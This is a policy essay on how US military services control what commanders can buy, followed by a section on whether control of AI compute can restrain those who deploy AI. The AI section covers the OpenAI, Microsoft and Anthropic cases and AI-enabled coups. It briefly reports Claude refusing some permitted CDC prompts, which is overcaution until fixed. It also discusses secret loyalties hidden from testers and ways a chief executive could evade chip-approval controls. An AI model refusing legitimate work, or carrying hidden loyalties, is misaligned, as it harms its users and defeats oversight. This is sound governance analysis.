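There is a good case for letting the services choose equipment, despite the usual complaint that the people who will fight do not choose it. The main reason is that a service has to support a unit for much longer than a commander stays in the job. Over twenty years, the imaginary bridging company costs $100 million to equip and $600 million to run (20 × $30 million). The commander who asked for it is in charge for about three of those years, or for none if the company arrives late. The Army has to pay for all twenty and recruit the sergeants who will lead the company in 2045.

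A commander with a budget would have good reason to spend it on threats that might appear within the next three years. Nobody would approve if Central Command saved money for submarines in the 2040s while militias were firing rockets at its bases. But if every commander spent this way, the department would spend too little on research and on replacing old equipment. The Navy's experience with its Japan-based destroyers suggests what might happen.

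Commanders would also have trouble sharing equipment. If neighboring regional commands bought different types of drone, the Army would have to train mechanics and stock spare parts for both. Units tend to move between regions in a crisis, and soldiers might then arrive without knowing how to use the equipment there. A service buying for all the commands can choose one type and send it wherever the Secretary decides.

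The services' judgments about the future are biased, however. Each service has favorite equipment and communities of officers who want more of it. A fighter pilot who has become an Air Force general may honestly overestimate how much the country needs fighters. Services also tend to undervalue things that mainly benefit others. The Air Force pays for transport aircraft, but the Army is one of their main users, so an Air Force short of money has some reason to cut them before bombers. Thinking further ahead does not correct these biases, and a service can always defend a favorite program by saying it is for a war twenty years away.

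Reed expected commanders with more assigned forces to plan further ahead. But each command would still get a new commander every few years, so the permanent staff would have to do the longer-term planning, and a new commander could overrule them.

The Secretary is the lowest-level official responsible for both this year's rockets and the submarines of the 2040s, and so has to weigh one against the other. Letting the services draft the budget while the Secretary's deputies hold a reserve seems reasonable, provided that the reserve is large enough to matter and the board uses it for needs the services have a reason to neglect. Transport aircraft and airfield defenses would be better candidates than another squadron of aircraft the Air Force already wanted.

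## Ways for commanders to get money outside the service's own choices

A commander who loses in the program review can still look for money elsewhere. Commanders can draw on a small emergency fund, tell Congress each year what the budget left out, and use a fast process for urgent wartime needs. In some regions they can also point to a budget initiative for the area. Congress usually adds this money to a service's accounts rather than giving it directly to the commander, and the service does the buying. US Special Operations Command is an exception because it has its own budget and can buy its own equipment.

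### Money for exercises and small emergencies

Section 166 of Title 10 requires the Secretary to send Congress a separate budget proposal for some of the combatant commands' activities. These can include joint exercises, training, contingencies and selected operations, but the Secretary consults the Chairman and then decides which to include. European Command could use this money to practice crossing the Vistula, but not to set up a bridging company.

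Section 166a covers the Combatant Commander Initiative Fund, which the Chairman controls. A commander can ask the Chairman for money during the year for needs such as base protection, communications, exercises or disaster relief. The process is quick, but Congress usually limits the fund to tens of millions of dollars a year for all commands combined. At most $20 million can be spent on expensive equipment, and nothing can be spent on an activity that Congress has refused to authorize. Equipping the imaginary bridging company would cost $100 million, five times the equipment limit.

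### Lists of what the budget left out

Under section 222a, each service chief and combatant commander must send Congress a list of unfunded priorities within ten days of the President's budget. According to PolicyRisk's *Unfunded Priorities of the Armed Forces and Combatant Commands* (2026), an item qualifies only if it is missing from the budget and needed for a war plan or another approved requirement. The officer must also have been willing to recommend it if more money had been available, unless the need arose too late for the budget.

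The services were routinely sending such lists by the mid-1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the 2013 defense authorization act, Congress encouraged officers to submit them through the Chairman and the Secretary. The 2017 act required officers to submit the lists and to send them to the congressional committees as well as to the Secretary and the Chairman, so the Secretary cannot lawfully block a list by failing to forward it.

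In the imaginary bridging dispute, the President's budget of February 2028 funds one new company instead of the three European Command wanted. European Command could list the other two as unfunded priorities within ten days, and Congress could add $200 million to the Army's accounts to equip them. But those two companies would also cost $60 million a year to run. In GAO's *DOD Should Address All Statutory Elements for Unfunded Priorities* (2025), officials from several parts of the department said they list only items that they can carry out within one year and that add no costs beyond those in the five-year plan, so a list suits a single purchase better than a permanent unit.

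Congress may also fund only the items it prefers. For fiscal year 2020 the Marine Corps listed two F-35B fighters and some spare parts. Marine officials told GAO that they got money for four more aircraft and none for the spares.

### How much Congress added

The lists for fiscal years 2020 to 2025 came to $134 billion, about 3 percent on top of the President's requests. For fiscal year 2026 they reached $53.7 billion. Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct a war with China, accounts for much of the recent growth:

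| Fiscal year | Indo-Pacific Command's list | What Congress added |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.5 billion | $542.4 million in a supplemental act; any further additions are hard to trace |
| 2025 | $11 billion | No separate total |
| 2026 | $11.9 billion | No separate total; Congress did not fully fund most items on the department's lists |
| 2027 | Nothing | – |

The command's list tripled between 2024 and 2025 because, its officials told GAO, earlier commanders had listed only the most important items, while the new leadership listed them all. The largest item for 2026 was $4.4 billion for unmanned systems, whose details are classified, according to Defense Daily's *Unmanned Systems Top Indo-Pacific Command’s $11.9 Billion Unfunded Priorities List*. The list also included $2.9 billion for ways to disrupt an enemy's communications, surveillance and targeting, according to Breaking Defense's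 *A look at the wish lists for CENTCOM, NORTHCOM, SOUTHCOM, INDOPACOM* (2025).

The $542.4 million for 2024 was about 15 percent of that year's list. Congress probably paid for other items in the ordinary budget, but the department's accounts do not separate them from similar spending. The closest public estimate is for the Air Force. For fiscal years 2020 to 2024, it requested $30.4 billion in the President's budget for activities connected with its lists and listed another $15.3 billion. It received $36.9 billion, $6.5 billion more than requested. Even if all the extra money had gone to listed items, it would have covered 42 percent of what the Air Force listed, and GAO found that some went elsewhere.

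For fiscal year 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended more than $20 billion for items on the lists. The enacted law did not fully fund most of them, according to a statement quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

In 2026 the lists of unfunded requirements nearly disappeared. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who heads Indo-Pacific Command, told a House committee that the budget request left him with none, though he was "never satisfied" with what he had, according to Breaking Defense's *FY27 budget request negates need for INDOPACOM spending wishlist* (2026). Central Command, the Marine Corps and several others also listed nothing. The Army, Navy and Air Force listed about $3 billion, all for construction, as Breaking Defense's *No unfunded requirements in FY27, say some services, COCOMs* reported.

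The obvious explanation is the size of the administration's request, which was $1.5 trillion, 44 percent more than the year before. But $350 billion of that depended on a separate future bill, so the officers were treating needs as funded before Congress had provided the money. They may also have been reluctant to tell Congress that so large a request was too small. A Secretary has influenced the lists before. In 2009 Secretary Robert Gates asked the service chiefs to show him theirs before sending them to Congress, and the total fell sharply.

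Congress can also add money without a list. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended about $92 billion more than the discretionary request, for munitions, drones, missile defense, shipbuilding and other purposes. This makes it harder to attribute earlier increases to the lists, since lawmakers who already want to spend more may just use them as a guide.

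### The Pacific Deterrence Initiative

Congress created the Pacific Deterrence Initiative in the 2021 defense authorization act to strengthen US forces in the Indo-Pacific, mainly west of the International Date Line. It consists of one annual report in which the Defense Department lists programs already in its budget that it thinks help deter China, and another in which the commander of Indo-Pacific Command sets out what the command needs. The initiative is "not a separate funding source", according to GAO's *Clearer Guidance Is Needed to Improve Visibility into Resourcing of Pacific Deterrence* (2025).

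Suppose the Marine Corps plans to spend $800 million on its forces in Okinawa next year. If its headquarters labels that money as part of the initiative, the initiative grows by $800 million, but the Marine Corps still buys only what it had already planned to buy.

The Marine Corps included its main force in Okinawa in the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, while the Navy left out its Pacific fleet because it had been paying for those ships before the initiative existed. The Defense Department's guidance calls for programs that "enhance" US forces but does not define the word. The initiative's total almost doubled from fiscal year 2022 to $9.9 billion in 2025, and GAO could not tell how much of the increase came from new effort and how much from applying the label more widely. Service officials described the initiative as mainly an accounting tool and did not use it to decide what to buy.

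The commander's report for fiscal year 2025 totaled $26.5 billion, of which the department had already approved $15.4 billion. The commander had assumed unlimited resources, but the commander's report and the department's also disagreed about programs that had funding. The commander included $940 million for anti-ship missiles, which the department's guidance excluded, and left out Army watercraft, which the department included.

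For fiscal year 2027, the department labeled $11.7 billion of its request as part of the initiative. According to ThePrint, the command's request for that year was put at $122 billion in Paparo's April 2026 report, which The Washington Times (2026) described as a 221-page guide for Congress. Because these estimates differ so much, a single regional total is a poor measure of a commander's influence.

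The European Deterrence Initiative gave the head of European Command more influence because for several years it had its own money. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Congress provided about $27 billion for the initiative between fiscal years 2015 and 2021, through war funding outside the regular budget. European Command proposed projects to the department's comptroller, who decided which to fund, and the projects did not have to compete with the services' other priorities. The initiative moved into the regular budget in fiscal year 2022. The department's request for it had fallen to $2.9 billion by 2025, and for 2026 the department did not report it separately.

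### Urgent operational needs

A joint urgent operational need is a commander's request for something that troops in a current operation lack, when the shortage could cause deaths or make the mission fail. The Joint Staff checks the request, and the Defense Department then directs a service or agency to meet it. The department's 2012 rules aimed for delivery within two years, so the process favors equipment that companies can already make. Congress also lets the Secretary of Defense waive some purchasing rules and redirect limited sums when a shortage has caused casualties or is likely to.

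European Command would probably not get its bridges this way in peacetime, because a slow river crossing in an exercise is a problem but does not expose tanks to enemy fire. A related procedure covers operations that commanders expect soon, so the request would be stronger if war looked close, but there would then be less time to build the bridges.

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress passed large war budgets on top of the regular one, so a service could often meet an urgent need without giving up a ship or an aircraft it had planned to buy. GAO reported in 2011 that the Defense Department had spent at least $76.9 billion on urgent needs over six fiscal years, and that at least 31 offices helped handle them. The department stopped requesting war money as a separate category in fiscal year 2022. Unless Congress passes a special act, an urgent need is therefore now more likely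 to displace something a service wants.

### Armored vehicles for Iraq

By early 2005 roadside bombs were the main cause of death among US troops in Iraq. Most troops traveled in Humvees, whose flat undersides caught the force of an explosion. A mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP) sits higher and has a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast to the sides. In February 2005 Brigadier General Dennis Hejlik, a Marine commander in western Iraq, sent the Marine Corps an urgent request for 1,169 MRAPs.

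The Marine Corps sent Humvees with more armor instead, and the request went no further. The Pentagon's inspector general later criticized the way Marine staff had handled it. In May and July 2006 Marines in Iraq asked for 1,185 vehicles, this time through Central Command's joint process. The Joint Staff approved the need, and in January 2007 the department signed contracts with nine companies.

Gates had become Secretary the month before. In April 2007 he read a newspaper report that no Marines had died in about 300 attacks on the new vehicles, and on May 2 he made them the department's highest-priority purchase. He also set up a task force to speed production and gave the manufacturers first claim on scarce materials. By September the department planned to buy 15,374, thirteen times as many as the Marines had asked for in 2006. It eventually spent over $40 billion on more than 27,000 vehicles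 for Iraq and Afghanistan.

The services had good reasons for caution. An MRAP cost between $500,000 and $1 million, several times as much as an armored Humvee. Many weighed 14 tons or more, so they were hard to transport, tended to roll over and could not cross weak bridges. The Army and Marine Corps were planning a lighter replacement for the Humvee and feared that buying MRAPs would use up the money for it. In 2005 many officials also expected the war to wind down before a large order could arrive.

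General James Conway, the Marine commandant, supported the purchase in early 2007. By that autumn he was openly wondering what the Marine Corps would do with the vehicles in five or ten years, and the Corps soon cut its order from about 3,700 to 2,300. His doubts proved reasonable. When the wars wound down, the services kept only part of the fleet, scrapped many vehicles and gave others to allies and American police departments.

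Analysts still dispute how many lives MRAPs saved. Gates credited them with saving thousands. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared casualties in Army units as their vehicles changed, and found that replacing lightly protected vehicles with armored Humvees saved lives at a reasonable cost, but that replacing those Humvees with MRAPs did not clearly save more. The Pentagon's figures for casualties per attack were much lower for MRAPs. Both results could be true if units with MRAPs took more dangerous roads or if insurgents built larger bombs, so the average effect on a unit's casualties is a poor guide to how well a vehicle protects soldiers when a bomb goes off.

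### Drones for Iraq and Afghanistan

Commanders in both wars also wanted more Predators, the Air Force drones that could watch a road or a house for most of a day. They counted supply in patrols, each of which kept one drone in the air around the clock. A patrol took about four aircraft, because while one was watching, the others were flying to or from the area or undergoing maintenance.

In an April 2008 speech to Air Force officers, Gates said getting more surveillance aircraft to the wars had been "like pulling teeth". That month he set up a task force to find more. A year later he announced an extra $2 billion for intelligence and surveillance, including enough for 50 patrols by fiscal year 2011. He said this was 62 percent more than the current level and 127 percent more than a year or so earlier, which implies earlier levels of about 31 and 22 patrols. In the same announcement he ended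 production of the F-22 fighter at 187 aircraft, far fewer than the Air Force wanted.

Staffing the patrols was harder than buying the aircraft. Each patrol used four Predators, which cost about $20 million with their ground equipment, so 28 more patrols would need about $560 million of equipment. Each patrol also needed pilots, camera operators and intelligence analysts day and night. The Air Force had to take pilots from other aircraft, and if it sent its drone instructors to fly missions, it could not train replacements. Its leaders also pointed out that a slow drone would not survive long against an enemy with modern air defenses.

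Gates dismissed the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff in June 2008. The official reason was the service's careless handling of nuclear weapons, though both had also disagreed with him about fighters and drones. The Air Force then quickly expanded its drone patrols, eventually reaching 65. In 2015 the department cut the number to 60 because drone pilots were leaving faster than the Air Force could train new ones. The Navy's destroyer crews suffered much the same strain, but in the Air Force's case Gates had pushed for the extra work over the service's objections.

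### The defense of Guam

Guam is a US territory in the western Pacific with a large air base and a submarine base, both within range of Chinese missiles. The Army has kept a missile defense battery there since 2013, but it protects against only some kinds of missile. Admiral Philip Davidson, who led Indo-Pacific Command from 2018 to 2021, made his first priority a system that would defend Guam against missiles from every direction.

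No single service was obviously responsible for building it. The Army operates most ground-based air defenses, the Navy owns the Aegis system that Davidson wanted to install on land, and the Missile Defense Agency develops such systems for both. Davidson argued that a land-based system would let three Navy destroyers do other work instead of guarding the island. The Navy would therefore have gained much of the benefit, though the Army might have had to supply many of the people.

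Davidson pressed the case with Congress as well as inside the department. In early 2021 he proposed spending more than $27 billion over six years on the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, with a new air defense system for Guam as one of its main purposes, according to Defense Daily's *INDOPACOM Seeking $27 Billion To Fund New Pacific Deterrence Initiative*. The system accounted for about $1.6 billion of the proposal, and Davidson wanted it working by 2026. Congress ordered studies of how to defend the island, and the department chose a more complicated design that spreads Army and Navy equipment over many sites.

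Large sums followed in the regular budget. The Army and the Missile Defense Agency listed these amounts for research and development under the initiative, probably most of it for Guam:

| Fiscal year | Army | Missile Defense Agency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $413 million | $473 million | $886 million |
| 2024 | $853 million | $632 million | $1,485 million |
| 2025 | $557 million | $699 million | $1,256 million |

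These figures are requests, but Congress provided nearly all the money the department requested under the initiative in those years. The requests for the three years total $3.6 billion, more than twice Davidson's estimate for six years. Even so, Indo-Pacific Command put the Guam system on its *FY2025 Unfunded Priorities List* to get more money for it.

In 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks put the Army in charge of acquiring the combined system, while the Missile Defense Agency continued to develop parts of it. In December 2024 the agency shot down a test missile near Guam using the Aegis equipment. But GAO reported in 2025 that the department had not decided how the Army would take over and support parts of the system, or how many soldiers it would need on the island and when. Davidson got the money, but the Army, which did not propose the system, still faces the problems of housing the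 soldiers and running the system for decades.

### Whether these routes undo deliberate choices

Critics object that the services and the Secretary have already weighed these items against everything else, and that their decision to leave one out means little if a commander can then ask Congress for it. Representative Adam Smith has called the lists a "forcing mechanism" for a larger defense budget, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the department should put its priorities in its budget. Secretary Lloyd Austin said in 2023 that he would support ending the legal requirement for the lists.

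Services can also abuse the lists. The Navy put a $1.7 billion destroyer on its list for fiscal year 2022, which led some lawmakers to question whether its official request reflected its real priorities. A service that expects Congress to add a popular ship can leave it out of its budget request and spend the money on something Congress likes less. Combatant commanders have less opportunity to do this because the services write the first draft of the budget.

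Supporters of the lists reply that Congress decides how to spend public money and needs to know what the department left out. Without the lists, lawmakers would see a budget that every general has to defend and little of what the generals argued about. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in 2021 that the lists gave lawmakers a "flexibility option". The MRAP dispute supports this view. The Marines' 2005 request for the vehicles stayed inside a service bureaucracy for more than a year while Congress was approving war money that could have paid for them.

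For this to work, lawmakers need to know why an item is missing from the budget. The law has required officers to explain this since 2023, but Indo-Pacific Command did not do so for most of the items on its 2025 list. Its officials told GAO that the services owned almost all of the items and that the command did not always know why a service had left one out. The Secretary must also rank all the items together, but for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 the Secretary instead sent letters stating that no item was more important than anything in the budget. This defends the department's choices, but it does not help a lawmaker with $5 billion to add choose among $30 billion of requests.

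Members of Congress have tried several times to repeal the requirement. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed repeal in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025) and again in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026). Another repeal bill went to the House Armed Services Committee on June 30, 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9549* (2026). Section 222a was still in force in September 2026. Keeping the lists and enforcing the duty to explain omissions seems better than repeal, because Congress cannot easily ask about items it doesn't know about, and it can always decline to fund the ones on the lists.

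### Purchasing compared with deployment

The services restrained commanders more through their control of purchasing than through their control of deployments. The Apaches for Kosovo were ready six weeks after the request, despite the Army's objections. More than two years passed between the first Marine request for MRAPs and Gates's order, and the factories then needed months to build them in large numbers. Davidson's target date for Guam's defenses has arrived, but the Army is still working out how to run them. A Secretary can overrule a service on both deployments and purchases, but only a deployment order can take effect within days.

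However, a service that fails to buy protective equipment makes an operation more dangerous without making it less likely. When MRAPs were in short supply, Marines in western Iraq drove the same routes in Humvees, and some probably died who would have survived in a better vehicle. With fewer drones, commanders still ordered raids but knew less about who was in the house. A shortage of something essential, such as transport aircraft, could prevent an operation, but as with the bridging company, it would restrict sound operations as well as foolish ones.

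Overruling the services was also expensive. Gates could buy 27,000 vehicles without canceling the Army's other plans largely because Congress was funding the war separately. The services' doubts about the vehicles' long-term use were mostly correct, but Gates was probably still right to buy many of them because soldiers needed protection immediately.

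## Whether control of AI compute can restrain those who deploy AI

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, which in practice means specialized chips and the data centers that house them. Deployment means putting a trained model to work, for example to answer customers' questions or sort intelligence reports, and it takes compute for as long as the model runs. So an organization that controls compute might restrain whoever wants to deploy AI, much as the Army might restrain European Command by withholding a brigade.

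In AI, the supplier can be a team that divides up chips inside an AI company, a cloud company that rents chips to customers, or a developer that supplies a model to a government. Since 2023, each arrangement has had at least one public test of whether the supplier can restrain the user. The people involved argued about contracts, privacy and free speech, so most of the parallels with how the military services supply brigades to commanders are inferences.

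### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to this work over the next four years. The following May, about six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received this compute. By then its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike also wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

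The pledge could be read in two ways. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. The team might have expected to use a fifth of them, or 20,000 chips, for the whole four years. The company could instead have read the pledge as a total to spread over four years, which would give the team 5,000 chips at a time. If OpenAI had a million chips by 2027, the team's share would be 2 percent on the first reading and 0.5 percent on the second.

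Superalignment requested compute, much as a combatant commander requests forces from the services. A commander who cannot get a brigade from the Army can appeal to the Secretary of Defense, who does not need the brigade for anything else. But OpenAI's executives were choosing between the safety team and products that brought in money, and no outsider had clear authority to hold them to the pledge.

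The case does not show what would happen if staff who controlled the chips refused to release them for a dangerous deployment. They could refuse within minutes by declining to start a job, but an executive could overrule or replace them almost as fast. The episode suggests that an advance promise would not protect them much.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm and confirmed that its standard terms prohibited such use. On September 25 the company's vice chair told employees that it had "ceased and disabled" some of the unit's storage and AI services (Smith 2025, *Update on ongoing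 Microsoft review*).

Microsoft had a veto, which no military service has. It owned the machines and could turn off a subscription without asking anyone. Israel's defense ministry had no authority over the company, and the two had no common superior who could reverse the decision. The cutoff came 50 days after the newspaper report, but it took Microsoft most of that time to find out what had happened.

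Microsoft had trouble finding out because it does not read its customers' content in this kind of investigation. An earlier review, which it described in May 2025, had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. This time, its reviewers examined the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence that the unit had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Unlike the Army, which knows the condition of its brigades better than anyone, Microsoft relied on journalists to learn what was on its servers.

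Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. The Guardian also reported that the unit seemed to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands in early August, weeks before Microsoft acted. The cutoff therefore probably made extra work for the unit and deprived it of some AI tools, but there is no public evidence that it ended the surveillance. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

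### Anthropic and the Defense Department

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced the dispute over these limits in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

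In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

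Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

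Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told every company doing business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

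The military still had Claude after the refusal, and Hegseth told Anthropic to keep supplying its services for up to six months. No one disputed in Lin's court that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The limits on use were purely contractual, so an official could have broken them without Anthropic being able to see it.

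A developer can also train limits into the model itself. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Such limits apply wherever the model is used. They resemble the Army's earlier choices about what to train Apache pilots for, which slowed General Clark in 1999 more than the Army's formal objection did. But the Defense Department tests each new Claude model before approving it, and can buy from another developer if it dislikes the refusals it finds. It would have good reason to call hidden limits sabotage.

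The department's best argument concerned emergencies. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Still, a commander under missile attack might have only minutes to act, and calling Anthropic could use them up. Military units need waivers too, but those come from the Secretary, who answers to the President.

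### Two courts and two laws

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to the two designations go to different courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company could therefore win one case and lose the other within a month.

Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond. The law that Hegseth used in that case, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Lin found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, because on March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Hegseth had also threatened to compel Anthropic's services as essential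 to national security.

The judge did not order the department to use Claude, and stressed that it could choose any vendor. Anthropic wanted to keep the department as a customer. A spokesperson told reporters that the company remained focused on "working productively with the government", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority", and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's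 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

If the September ruling stands, a supplier that insists on limits could be designated a supply chain risk as well as lose a contract. The trade association CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can count as such a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

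Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the department and turn down its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of something the department depends on. This argument is strong where a supplier could interrupt a mission, but weaker here because Anthropic could not switch Claude off. Thayer's broader point, that voters can remove a President who uses AI badly but cannot remove Amodei, is harder to answer.

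Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Hegseth's order to military contractors also threatened Anthropic's supply of compute. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud services to the military, so on a literal reading of the order both would have had to stop renting to it. Lin held that the order had no basis in the statute. If the order had taken effect, the government would have used control of compute to restrain the supplier.

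The cases so far look like this:

| Supplier | Who could refuse | How fast | Who could overrule | Another source for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, to its own safety team | Executives | At once | The board | None within the company |
| Microsoft, to an Israeli unit | Microsoft | 50 days after the press report | Nobody involved | Reportedly Amazon |
| Anthropic, to the Defense Department | Anthropic, for new terms and new models | After months of talks, with no way to shut off existing copies | Possibly the President, under the Defense Production Act | OpenAI and other vendors |

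### Cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries

Governments make banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues proposed a similar role for cloud companies in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). The companies would keep AI systems secure, record who uses large amounts of compute, verify what customers report about their work, and cut off those who break the rules.

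Cloud companies already have much of the information in their billing records. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second and does useful work 40 percent of the time performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so reaching the threshold in that time would take about 32,000 such chips. A cloud company would notice a rental that large without having to read the customer's data.

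Deployment is much harder to recognize than training. Transcribing intercepted phone calls takes the same software and the same kind of chips as transcribing calls to a bank's help desk. Microsoft could measure how much data its Israeli customer stored, but it could not tell whose voices were on the recordings. A cloud company could therefore help a regulator identify who is training large models, but it would often miss harmful uses of models that already exist.

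A customer could also rent 8,000 chips from each of four companies, and the regulator would have to combine their records to see the whole training run. The largest developers can avoid the check more simply by owning data centers, as Google does, because they would then be reporting on themselves. Microsoft and Amazon rent out compute but have also invested heavily in AI developers, so they might be slower to report a company they partly own than one of its rivals.

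The most serious objection is that a government able to order cloud companies to cut off dangerous users could also order them to cut off its critics. Hegseth's order to military contractors makes this worry plausible. Requiring a court order before any cutoff would help, although a harmful deployment might be over before a judge ruled. Record keeping and identity checks seem easier to defend than enforcement powers, since an error in a record does much less damage than a mistaken shutdown.

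### Dividing control inside an AI company

A chief executive who controls a company's chips and its best models could use them to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger. People who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom refused. AI workers could make that cooperation unnecessary. The paper warns about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, secret loyalties that testers would miss, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. It recommends that developers make their models refuse to help with coups, audit them for hidden loyalties, and give several independent parties access to powerful capabilities.

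Suppose the chief executive of a company with 100,000 chips wants to use 30,000 of them for a secret project over a weekend. If each chip can run ten copies of a model, the project would have 300,000 AI workers. A chief executive with sole control of the chips could get them with one instruction to an engineer, and customers would notice only that the service was slow.

Now suppose that under the company's rules, any project that needs more than 5,000 chips requires approval from two officers who do not report to the chief executive, and every job goes into a log that an outside auditor can read. The chief executive could split the work into six projects of exactly 5,000 chips, so the rule has to count related projects together. The chief executive could also label the work as product testing, which might get it past the officers unless the auditor inspects a sample of jobs. If the chief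 executive fires one of the officers, the rules could require the company to notify the board and the auditor immediately, much as the President has to notify Congress after removing a member of the Joint Chiefs before the member's term ends.

These rules would barely slow ordinary work, since a few hours' wait hardly matters to a training run that lasts three months. They would also give the two officers power of their own, which they might use to extract favors. The rules would be safer if the officers could block a large project but not start one.

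Formal authority may still fail when the staff side with the chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's compute, offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back in charge within five days. The board may have been wrong to fire him, and it explained its decision badly. But if a chief executive can take the staff to another company with plenty of chips, a veto over the first company's chips is a much weaker restraint.

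An outside auditor is also little use against a government that is itself misusing AI, especially if the auditor depends on that government for a license or contracts.

### How forces differ from compute

The Army and European Command have a common superior, who hears the Army's objection before deciding. No one had that role in Anthropic's dispute. Hegseth was the customer's senior official and also decided what would happen to the supplier, and the President sided with him. Courts heard Anthropic's complaint, but they were considering whether the punishment was legal, not whether autonomous weapons were a good idea. Inside an AI company, the chief executive may be the supplier, the user and the judge of disputes between them.

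California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. These protections are closer to whistleblowing than to nonconcurrence, because the employee has no right to be heard before the company goes ahead.

A brigade's soldiers have a legal duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. The brigade's movements are also hard to hide, because soldiers talk to their families and people film the trains carrying their tanks. An administrator, by contrast, can move 30,000 chips from one job to another without anyone outside the building knowing. An AI model running on those chips might refuse a task, but only if its developer trained it to and nobody has since trained the refusal out. Davidson and colleagues also make this comparison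 with soldiers.

Services mostly complain about wear on their units, whereas Microsoft and Anthropic objected to what the customer was doing or might do. The companies' objections were more relevant to preventing abuse, but they had less information than a service has, and their customers had more alternatives. Central Command cannot get an armored brigade from a competing Army, but if several developers sell similar models, a customer turned down by some can buy from the one with the fewest conditions. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would prevent this, though Congress would then be restraining the customer, rather than the suppliers doing so.

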